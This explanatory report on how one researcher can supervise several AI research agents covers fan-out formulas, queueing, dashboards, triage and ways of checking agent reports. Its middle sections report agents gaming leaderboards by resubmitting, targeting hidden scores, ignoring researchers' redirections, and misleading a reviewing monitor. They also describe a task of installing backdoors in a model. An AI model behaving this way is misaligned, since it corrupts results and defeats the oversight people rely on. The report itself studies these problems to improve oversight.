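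Interaction time has to include everything the researcher does for an agent. If reading each result takes another 20 minutes, interaction time rises to 32 minutes and the maximum falls to 1 + 60/32, or about 2.9 agents. The researcher can fit at most 15 interactions into an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. With 30 agents, each would get the researcher's attention every other day on average.

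Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest finding out how many robots a person can keep busy and then using the formula backwards:

interaction time = neglect time / (fan-out − 1)

A researcher who can keep three agents busy with one-hour runs must be spending about 30 minutes on each interaction, even if they type for only five of those minutes. Olsen and Wood developed this method of estimating interaction time further in *Fan-out*.

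### When agents have to wait

The rule assumes perfect timing. If every run took exactly 60 minutes and every interaction exactly 12, the researcher could stagger the six agents so that each finished just as the researcher became free. In practice, an agent can crash after five minutes, or two can finish at the same time.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the rule:

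maximum agents = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

An agent may have to wait because the person is helping another agent, or because the person hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when nobody had noticed their problem. Including waiting time lowered the predicted maximum number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people tested each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

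For research agents, too, a delay in noticing that an agent has stopped can matter as much as the work itself. If the researcher takes 15 minutes on average to notice, the maximum in the example falls from six agents to 1 + 60/27, or about 3.2.

The formula is less accurate when agents queue for help, because it counts an agent's waiting time as the researcher's time, even though the researcher is helping another agent during the wait. A model from factory engineering handles queues better. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes several machines that break down at random and one person who repairs them. Here the machines are agents, and an agent "breaks down" whenever it needs the researcher.

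Let r be neglect time divided by interaction time. If both times vary exponentially, so that most are shorter than average and a few are much longer, the probability that k of n agents are running is

pₖ = (rᵏ / k!) / (1 + r + r²/2! + … + rⁿ/n!)

The researcher is free only when all n agents are running, and so is busy for a fraction 1 − pₙ of the time. The average number of agents running is r × (1 − pₙ).

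With six agents that each run for an average of 60 minutes and then need an average of 12 minutes of the researcher's time, r is 5 and p₆ is 0.19. The researcher is busy 81% of the time. On average, about four agents are running, 0.8 are with the researcher and 1.2 are waiting. The average wait is about 17 minutes. Agents wait even though the researcher has free time, because some finish running while the researcher is busy with another agent.

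The table shows how the average numbers change with more agents and longer interactions.

| Agents | Running (12-minute interactions) | Waiting | Running (32-minute interactions) | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

When each interaction takes 32 minutes, going from three agents to ten raises the average number running at once by less than 0.5, because the added agents spend most of their time waiting in the queue.

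In this model, the number of agents running depends on the average run length and on how much interaction times vary, but not on how much run lengths vary. A researcher therefore gains more from making interactions predictable, for instance by having every agent report in the same format, than from making all runs the same length.

A person who is always busy may also work less well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The researcher in the example is busy 60% of the time with four agents and more than 70% with five. The 70% limit comes from tasks such as controlling aircraft, where a late response can be disastrous, so it may be too strict for research.

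### The cost of switching between agents

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, regaining context on its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as instructions. They expect regaining context to be the main limit on how many robots one person can run, because it remains even if the robots become very capable. It also takes longer as the number of robots grows, since the person has more to keep in mind.

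This means that the rule can overestimate the maximum. Suppose an interaction takes 12 minutes with one agent and two minutes longer for each additional one. With n agents it takes 10 + 2n minutes, so the maximum has to satisfy

n = 1 + 60 / (10 + 2n)

The solution is about 4.2 agents, compared with six if interaction time stayed at 12 minutes.

Programmers who run several agents describe the same difficulty. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research, who regularly do this. One of them became absorbed in one window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Another, who compared running three sessions to being a quarterback, sometimes missed alerts. Several kept a written record of what the agent had tried and decided in each session, to read when they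 returned.

Choosing similar tasks should also help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person switching between different kinds of robot has to recall what each can do as well as where it is. A researcher supervising work on six sycophancy remedies can reuse much of the same background knowledge, but would have to start over on an unrelated study.

### Longer runs can mean more to read

The obvious way to supervise more agents is to have each one work alone for longer. If neglect time doubles to 120 minutes and interaction time stays at 12, the maximum rises from six agents to 11. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that Claude Code is already working alone for longer.

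But an agent that works for longer usually has more to report. Suppose each interaction takes 12 minutes plus 20 minutes of reading for every hour the agent has worked. The maximum is then

maximum agents = 1 + neglect time / (12 + neglect time / 3)

The researcher can supervise 2.9 agents if each run lasts one hour and 3.8 if each lasts eight hours. Even if runs lasted for weeks, the researcher could not keep more than four agents busy, because each hour of an agent's work would still need 20 minutes of reading.

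Reading time doesn't have to grow this way. An agent working on a scored task can try 50 methods overnight and return the best one with its score. The researcher then has to understand only that method, which is one reason Anthropic could leave its teams of agents alone for days. In open-ended work, the researcher often needs to know which paths the agent took and why, so a longer run takes longer to understand.

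Preparation can also cancel the benefit of longer runs. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time, but only if the user first describes the world and the goal in formal logic. Writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves. If a researcher spends an hour writing a contract for each three-hour run, they can supervise at most four agents, fewer than with one-hour runs and 12-minute interactions.

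A long neglect time isn't a benefit by itself. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases the time until it needs help. A slower agent would likewise let the researcher supervise more agents without getting more done.

### How many agents people run

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people, most of whom usually ran two to four agent sessions at once. Eight usually ran three. The most each person had ever run was generally between three and eight, though one had delegated small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. They often started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

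Larger datasets show lower numbers. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, analysed 30 days of Claude Code data in *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*. Among its users, 84% never ran more than two sessions at once, and only 4.7% ever ran four or more. Even this last group ran a single agent for over 80% of its active time. The figures leave out subagents and any agents from other companies. Jellyfish suggests that limited attention keeps people from running more agents, but the data would look the same if users had nothing else worth delegating. Jellyfish also has a commercial interest in showing that companies need better tools for managing agents.

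Usage is higher at OpenAI, where the number of researchers running four or more agents at some point in the day rose during 2026. That count includes subagents, which take up little of a person's attention, so it doesn't show how many agents each person was supervising. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

Agents still needed help with long tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort tasks by whether they succeeded and how long they would take a person. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a researcher can't usually start such a task and expect to return only for the result. This figure doesn't give a neglect time for the formula, because an agent may finish a six-hour human task much faster and the figure doesn't show when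 people intervened.

### Five practices and a test of a dashboard

From their interviews, Long and colleagues identified five practices for supervising several agents. The last column relates each one to the fan-out rule.

| Practice | What people do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divide the work and give each agent its files, limits and criteria for success | Longer neglect time |
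| Isolating | Keep agents on separate files, branches or projects | Longer neglect time, and fewer conflicts to resolve |
| Logging | Record what each session has tried and decided | Shorter interaction time |
| Observing | Arrange the sessions so that one glance covers them all | Less time waiting unnoticed |
| Triaging | Decide which agent needs attention first | Less time lost in the queue |

People most often missed agents' questions and errors, which were also the signals that needed the fastest response.

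Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that supports all five practices. It analyses which tasks depend on one another, saves a record of each session, and displays every agent on a dashboard that flashes when one needs help. Sixteen participants used it for one small software project and worked without it on another, in 20-minute blocks of six tasks each.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
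|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of switching context instead of making progress (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

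Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute and used about one more agent at their peak. The last two differences in the table were not statistically significant. The tool made it easier to notice that an agent needed help, but not to decide what help it needed.

Some participants also felt they understood less of the work. Two said that checking each session by hand had made them reconstruct what the agent was doing, which helped them remember it. Another admitted to "not thinking as hard" with the tool. So some of the effort a dashboard removes may be useful, because the researcher needs that understanding to spot a bad approach.

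Participants in the study didn't have to read the code carefully or merge it, so they supervised the extra agent under conditions much closer to the 12-minute interaction than to the 32-minute one. A safety researcher who has to read every result might gain much less. Participants also used the whole tool at once, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the dashboard and how much from the planning.

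A dashboard can also distract from the work. In the drone experiment, one version of the software predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators using it spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, which then waited longer in the queue.

### Deciding which agent to help first

Triage can reduce the harm from waiting without making any interaction shorter. The simplest method is to take the agents in turn, but an urgent question may then wait behind several trivial ones. Software can instead rank the agents by how much help they seem to need. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a bad ranking can be worse than taking turns. If the software always puts the robot making the least progress first, it will keep sending the person back to a robot with a broken wheel, which they should abandon. In the same way,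 a researcher could spend the day helping an agent with a remedy for sycophancy that will never work.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show mathematically that no method can always choose correctly if it scores each question separately. Adapted to the sycophancy project, their example has three agents:

- The first has an urgent question, with a 75% chance of finding the answer in the project's notes.
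- The second has a less urgent question, with a 10% chance of finding the answer.
- The third has the least urgent question, which only the researcher can answer.

If only the first two agents are waiting, the researcher should answer the first agent's urgent question while the second searches the notes. Once the third agent is also waiting, the researcher should start with the second, because the first will probably find its own answer, leaving the researcher free to help the third. In the model, this order performs about 4% better than answering the urgent question first.

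Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a rule that estimates how much each pair of agents would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, it reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model requires the probability that each agent will find an answer, which a researcher can only guess. It also assumes that every answer takes the same time and is correct, so it suits answering short questions better than reading research results.

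Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. In one example, adding a single piece of independent work makes it better for the agent to ask at once than to search first, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. They conclude that people shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. A research contract could include a second task, such as drafting the methods section, for the agent to work on while it waits for an answer.

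### Batching and summaries

Batching, or saving up several results and reading them together, shortens the average interaction because the researcher has to recall the context only once per batch. Suppose remembering the experiment takes five of the 12 minutes in each interaction. Three related results would take 36 minutes separately but 26 together, or just under nine minutes each, which raises the maximum from six agents to almost eight.

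With batching, the agents that finish first have to wait for the others, so it works best when those agents have more work queued up or the researcher would be away anyway. It works well for the six remedies, because the researcher has to compare them in the end, but badly for questions, since an agent may not be able to continue without an answer.

If a five-minute summary replaces 20 minutes of reading, interaction time falls from 32 minutes to 17 and the maximum rises from 2.9 agents to 4.5. But if the researcher doubts one summary in three and goes back to the full result, the average interaction takes about 24 minutes and the maximum is 3.5. Summaries can also hide errors, so the researcher may save time by missing something important. Long and colleagues recommend giving people a quick way to get from a summary to the code and evidence behind it.

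### A rehearsal with stronger agents

METR ran a two-hour role-playing exercise to find out how supervision would change with much more capable agents. In the exercise, set in February 2026, two researchers and a manager played themselves and pretended to have agents that could complete half of all well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours. Thomas Kwa, who ran the exercise, decided how well the agents did on tasks that were harder to check. The players completed two simulated days and wrote down every hour what they and their agents were doing.

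Most players guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the agents of early 2026. Kwa warns that these guesses may be too optimistic. Players spent little time developing ideas, because an agent could build a first version as soon as they had one. They spent their time understanding results or, when a task was near the limit of what the agents could do, checking them. By the second day, one player was fully occupied with working out what his colleagues' agents had built.

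The players also had to plan their days around the agents. The agents could do about 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score, and the researcher still has to read the results in the morning. Kwa expects people to run several projects at once until switching between them takes too much effort, and then to spend the extra time improving each one.

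Even very fast agents wouldn't remove a project's other delays. Kwa sketches a future METR project that takes about 42 days but includes only about eight hours of agent work. Most of the time is spent running evaluations, waiting for access to a model and getting feedback from other people.

One player, Tom Cunningham, compared the experience to being a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a laboratory and mostly reviews other people's work. He thinks many principal investigators have no time to follow detailed arguments, which gives their students little reason to check their arguments and can lead to superficial papers. This worried him less with agents, because other agents can check the work cheaply. But the exercise couldn't test whether those checks would be good enough, since the agents and their results were imaginary.

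### Is attention a bottleneck?

The alignment researcher who found that agents keep taking similar approaches thinks human attention limits the whole system. Anyone with the money can start 100 research agents today, but someone then has to make sense of 100 reports. The researcher estimates that alignment has a few thousand researchers, perhaps 30 of them highly productive, and thinks they shouldn't spend their time on poor reports. The researcher is building an interface that condenses the work of many agents into something one person can learn from. So far, it has handled only three agents at a time and isn't yet better than working with them directly.

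*Human-Guided Agentic Research* agrees that attention is scarce but objects to calling people a bottleneck. It responds to a post in which Anthropic predicted that human review would slow down AI development once people could no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. The agenda argues that the label reduces people to checking work after the fact, when they could be guiding it, and makes them look like an obstacle that should be removed.

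The fan-out rule has the same weakness, because it counts any reduction in human attention as an improvement. A researcher who approves every result without reading it has an interaction time near zero and can nominally supervise any number of agents. In the formula, this looks the same as a real improvement, such as a clearer report.

One idea from METR's exercise shows how people could gradually lose their role. Cunningham suggested having agents predict the comments that particular colleagues would make on a report, so that its author could improve it before asking them. This makes better use of the colleagues' time, but an organisation in a hurry might decide the predictions were good enough and skip the colleagues.

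Someone can see human attention as the limit and still want to keep people involved. The researcher building the interface deliberately keeps humans as the final decision-makers and asks how much better their judgement could become. But calling their work guidance wouldn't protect it if a company could get similar results faster without it.

The objection is stronger as advice about where people should spend their attention. The agenda proposes research into tools that show a person an agent's decisions and let them step in at the important ones. In the sycophancy project, the researcher could spend ten minutes with an agent when it chooses its training data, before the agent spends a day on a remedy that only teaches the model to contradict people. Guiding agents also takes time, so the researcher would have to skim or skip some finished reports.

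## Checking what the agents report

When a run ends, the researcher has a score, a report and long logs, and has to decide how much of them to believe. Knowing the subject well isn't always enough to judge this. One group of alignment researchers reviewed the logs of three of its own projects and found that the people in charge had missed bad work in one and good work in another.

### Three projects

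In each project, a team of four to six Claude agents worked on one task, usually for about 16 hours. An agent submitted each finding as a pull request with a hypothesis and a result, which the other agents could read and see comments on. A hidden evaluation scored each submission and posted the score on a leaderboard. A run produced a couple of hundred pull requests. The agents never saw the hidden questions, but they could still learn what raised the score because they saw a new one after every submission.

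The first team had to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as the colour red with dogs and triangles, so that the model could fill in the rest of a bundle from one or two members. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data, as long as the model stayed coherent. The leaderboard showed steady improvement. The researcher, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone well and that every agent had stayed focused, but hadn't noticed what three of them did. One dropped its own work to copy a competitor's. Another decided that the public test was uninformative and worked directly on raising the hidden score. A third concluded that the differences between top scores were mostly noise, and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row so that one might score higher by luck. None of this spoiled the overall result.

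The second team had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The backdoor had to survive later training without making the model less capable. The evaluation retrained each submitted model in a fixed way and then tested the backdoor and the model's general abilities. This was too easy, and the scores reached their maximum almost at once. So the agents designed harder tests of their own, improved their methods against those, and found a way to install backdoors that random retraining doesn't remove. When the group repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new team also noticed the problem and built harder tests.

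The group considers this by far its most successful run. It thinks the agents did better because they couldn't chase the score and were free to pursue the purpose behind it. That may be right, but the evidence comes from two runs of one task. The next step in that task was also fairly obvious, since anyone who finds a retraining attack too weak can try a stronger one.

The third task was the most open-ended, and the group expected little from it. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the safety researchers who use it. Language models judged the post. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the wording and the order of sentences. The agents had found that the judging was noisy, with the same text scoring 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting the post to get a higher score.

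The researchers tried to correct this three times during the run:

- They asked the agents in comments to try something new. The agents rephrased a little more than before, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed how much each part of the score counted. The agents studied the new scoring, decided that it was noisy too, and went back to resubmitting.
- They supplied a draft that a researcher had written independently, as a fresh starting point. The agents submitted it, saw that it didn't score highly, and went back to resubmitting.

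The agents put the original prompt's instruction to maximise the score above the later requests. A rerun with a different Claude model, no interventions and 16 hours instead of six went similarly. The group suspects that its instructions made things worse. It had fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for evidence on only one side, which may have suggested to the agents that honest research wasn't the point.

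### Asking the agents what they are doing

The group found most of these problems with a method it calls a check-in. It branches off an agent's conversation partway through the run and, in that branch, asks what the agent's current goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition, a leaderboard or a single winner. Another model then compares the agent's answers and behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and scores the agent from 0, if it pursues only the measurement, to 100, if it pursues the intended outcome. A sudden drop in the score shows the researcher where to start reading. The group can also run check-ins after the work has finished.

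The agents often answered frankly. The one that submitted near-identical versions explained that only its best score would count, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

But an agent can lie in a check-in, so the group warns against relying on the method too heavily. The second question also hints at what the researcher suspects, which may influence the answer. And a check-in covers only what an agent is trying to do, so an agent with a bug in its scoring script could get 100 and still report a false result.

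The logs are hard to read directly because the agents write in more private shorthand the longer a run lasts. Late in the backdoor run, the title of one pull request included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2". The agents seemed to be doing reasonable work by then, but the researchers still had to find out what it was.

The group thinks that researchers faced with hundreds of such titles tend to ask an AI to search the logs for what they already expect to find. In the first project, this led the researcher to judge the work too favourably. In the rerun of the third, it led the researcher to write off the whole run, but check-ins turned up stretches of real research. One agent, restarted with an empty context window, stopped resubmitting posts and collected data from an online forum for alignment research. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise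 its score.

### Cheating in Anthropic's two studies

The agents in Anthropic's studies also looked for ways to raise their scores without doing the research. In April, Wen and colleagues found that agents could do well on the maths and coding tasks by exploiting patterns in the data, without learning anything from the weak teacher. So they ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to exploit. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

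In August, Chen and colleagues had a Claude model read the record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and rate each part for suspicion from 1 to 5. A second Claude model reviewed the suspicious attempts in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Of these, 26 were reruns in search of a lucky score, ten built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden step. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none won.

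The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor and the agents were all Claude models, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

Resubmission was the most common kind of cheating in August, and it spread to the whole team in the blog-post project. A leaderboard that keeps each agent's best score rewards resubmission. Averaging all the scores for the same submission would remove most of the reward, although agents could still submit slight variations.

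### What each check catches

The researcher on the sycophancy project can use several checks, and each one misses something.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Gains that only exist on the questions the agents worked on | Flaws that the hidden questions share with the visible ones |
| Description frozen before the result | Explanations invented afterwards | A bad idea, accurately described |
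| Comparison of description with code | Undeclared data or steps | A mistake that is in both |
| Reruns with new seeds | Lucky training runs | Errors that recur every time, such as a faulty scoring script |
| Random sample of logs | Common problems that nobody thought to look for | Rare problems |

A held-out test is more useful the more it differs from the visible one. Wen and colleagues chose some maths and coding test questions that differed from the training questions, but methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on them. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets. A held-out test also stops being independent once a researcher uses it to choose between methods. For each failure, Chen and colleagues selected the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark for further testing, so they relied on Petri for an independent test.

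In the same study, the frozen description of a method had to include its training objective, data and settings. People couldn't rerun every method, so they needed a written explanation of each one. A monitoring model compared the description with the code. It rejected the method if the code did anything materially different, or if the description left out a detail needed to repeat the work. After approval, any edit to the code required a new review.

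Rerunning an experiment with new seeds shows whether a gain was luck, but a new team of agents may repeat the old team's mistakes. In the blog-post project, both teams chose Claude's share of the changes to a popular testing program as their main evidence, without any suggestion from the researchers.

Choosing logs at random keeps the researcher from looking only where they expect trouble, but a small sample can miss rare problems. If 39 of 1,601 logs contain cheating, a random sample of 20 has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 50 has a 71% chance. If one log in five has the same fault, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include an example.

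### Tracing each number to its source

The researcher also has to check that the numbers in a report belong where the agent has put them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by nine research agents and finds that most unsupported numbers are real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Suppose a report claims that training on pairs of answers makes the model stick to the truth 55% of the time. That number may well be in the results folder, but as the score for a different remedy. Searching the files for the number would therefore miss almost every error of this kind.

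A stricter program can trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe. The one in *Beyond fabrication* was rarely wrong when it certified a claim, but it failed to certify many correct claims, sometimes because several similar results matched equally well. The researcher should check any uncertified number by hand. *Beyond the Text* (2026) goes further with a system that compares a paper's claims with its code, then reruns parts of the work to collect evidence.

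Flaws in automated research are hard to detect from the final report alone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for four kinds of flaw: convenient benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics, and reporting only the best results. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. This is partly because the two research systems they tested sometimes made their own datasets, or used only part of the data they had been given, without mentioning it in the paper. Newer models may be better auditors, but they still can't find such omissions from the paper alone.

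The way agents keep their records also affects how well their claims can be checked. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research systems, inflated half, and asked auditing agents which were false. The auditors did worse on the two systems whose evidence was scattered across separate experiments. This is another reason to have all six sycophancy agents report in one format, with each claim next to the run that supports it.

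An AI reviewer can't replace these checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results held up. It also cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down statements that pointed out risks. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that made-up results may leave no trace in the code, and argues that checks need evidence the agents don't control. For the sycophancy project, the researcher should therefore keep the winning model and score it again on a machine the agents can't reach.

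### The best of 150 scores

A score can overstate how well a method works, even if it was measured correctly and honestly, because the researcher picked it for being the highest. This applies to the August study, where each winner came from roughly 150 scored methods.

Suppose 150 remedies for sycophancy are all equally good, and each would make the model stick to the truth on 60% of all possible questions. The benchmark has 200 questions, about the average in the August study. Chance then moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of

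√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent scores lies, on average, 2.65 standard deviations above the true value, which is about nine points. The winner will seem to stick to the truth on 69% of questions. If the untrained model did so on 40%, the winner appears to close 48% of the gap, when every remedy really closes 33%.

In practice some remedies are better than others, so the winner owes less to luck. If the remedies' true quality and the chance errors both follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by about

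2.65 × noise² / √(noise² + quality²)

where noise is the standard deviation of the chance errors and quality is that of the remedies' true scores. With 3.5 points of noise and 6 points of real variation, this comes to 4.7 points. It would be less if every remedy faced the same 200 questions, because an unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores together and favours none of them.

The researcher can remove this bias by testing the winner once on new questions and reporting only the new score. Testing five finalists and reporting the best score brings some of the bias back. If the five are equally good, the best score on another 200 questions will be about four points too high.

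### Errors that nobody recognises

All these checks depend on someone being able to spot errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people often can't spot errors in the judgements that matter most in alignment research, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

Their argument concerns a future in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goal. To make that estimate, someone has to judge how much an honesty test or a similar proxy reveals about a model's behaviour in use, and how to combine the results of many studies. People make systematic errors in both judgements.

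Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce so much work that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

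Combining results can go wrong even when every study is sound. Suppose ten papers each make it twice as likely that a model is safe as that it isn't, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and if it is wrong the papers show nothing. The chance that the model is unsafe is then

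0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or 5%, about fifty times higher. Agents that share a model and its training are likely to share assumptions of this kind. One reader of the paper compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008, when analysts had estimated how defaults were linked from years in which house prices only rose.

Other sciences recover from bad judgements because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous model, and nobody can safely release a misaligned superintelligence to see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, contrasts this with training an AI to make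 money, where a company can start with a virtual trading account, move on to a real one, and learn from its losses at each step.

Another reader thought the paper exaggerated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people will know agents' research contains errors and will trust it less. Millions of papers by agents might then shift opinion only as much as thousands of papers by people, which would waste most of the work but wouldn't fool anyone. This argument assumes that people will know how much less to trust the research. The researcher in the first of the three projects knew that agents can game a score, but still reported that every agent had done valuable work.

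### Do scored tasks avoid the problem?

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is to give agents only work that doesn't depend on a person's judgement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and he proposes using a lot of it to help automate the rest safely. Chen and colleagues defended their own study this way at first, but later softened the claim.

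The three projects are a fair but small test of this reply. The group chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often things go wrong. The blog-post project counts least, because language models judged the post, which isn't an objective benchmark. The other two had the kind of score the reply relies on, an automatic measurement on data the agents hadn't seen.

In the backdoor project, the score almost immediately stopped measuring what the researchers wanted. They could see this because it reached its maximum. If the test had been slightly harder, the agents might have spent 16 hours raising the score, and the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the rising curve. The group says that in many of its runs, the metric doesn't quite capture what the researcher has in mind, and the agents pursue the metric instead.

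The agents dealt with the problem by designing better tests, which worked well here. Bowkis and colleagues consider it risky in general to let agents design metrics, because a hidden flaw in a metric will carry over into all the research that uses it. The group still had to check that the final result was correct.

So the reply holds for one question, whether a method raises a given score. Agents can't get a higher benchmark score by being persuasive, though they might win over a human reviewer that way. But someone still has to judge whether the score measures the right thing, and Bowkis and colleagues are worried about that kind of judgement.

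An engineer who tests robots and other physical AI systems suggested a way to measure part of this judgement. The researcher lists the situations that matter, records which of them the tests cover, and adds new ones as they are found. This can't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, or how to combine results that depend on one another, and the list is never complete. It would still help with the sycophancy project, where the researcher could list the ways a user might put pressure on the model and would soon see whether any test includes a user who is right.

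## How much more work gets done

Suppose the six agents on the sycophancy project run for ten hours each, and five finish their contracts. The finished work would have taken the researcher 40 hours without AI, but the researcher spends ten hours writing instructions and checking results. The agents have then run for 60 hours, finished five tasks and saved 30 hours of human time. None of these numbers measures the research value of the results. If the best remedy is the one the researcher would have tried first anyway, the other four results add less than you would expect from the hours saved.

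### Runtime and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures runtime, so an hour an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as an hour spent on a good one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, including subagents' hours. A researcher could reach roughly that total with three agents running through the working day, or one running day and night. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked.

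OpenAI also has some evidence about finished tasks. Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at researchers' tasks, both short and long. The company left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, so the results may exclude much of the open-ended work.

The number of experiments is a slightly better measure of research value. Experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached the highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. Researchers used Codex more over the same period, but the company's computing power also grew significantly. More computing power lets people run more experiments even without agents, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

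The futurist Ramez Naam compares this rise with the growth in agent use. By Naam's figures, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a fixed power of tokens, the exponent would be

ln 1.6 / ln 124 ≈ 0.1

and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. Two points in time can't establish such a law, and agents do useful work that doesn't appear in a count of experiments. For example, several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

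### How METR estimated the time saved

METR's February 2026 analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff tried to measure human time saved. For each person and day, METR calculated

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours spent with AI

To estimate the hours spent with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several sessions, so a researcher who typed to three agents in each of six windows would be counted as spending one hour rather than three. The method can miss time spent checking, because a researcher who reads a result for half an hour without typing may add nothing to the total.

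METR used two language models to estimate how many hours the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised each transcript but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful parts of the work. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed and abandoned tasks, time spent setting up agents, and repairs to simple bugs that the agent had introduced.

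METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one person estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The judge was within a factor of two or three on average, with some larger misses. On a logarithmic scale, its estimates correlated at 0.83 with the human ones, where 1 is perfect. With errors this large and so few comparisons, the method can distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but it can't reliably distinguish 4 from 6.

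### Concurrency and time savings

The best estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6. When METR resampled each person's days to see how much the estimates might vary, the range widened to about 1.5 to 13. The last column of the table divides each person's factor by their average number of main agents, the ones they dealt with directly.

| Staff member | Main agents at once | All agents at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor | Factor per main agent |
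|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
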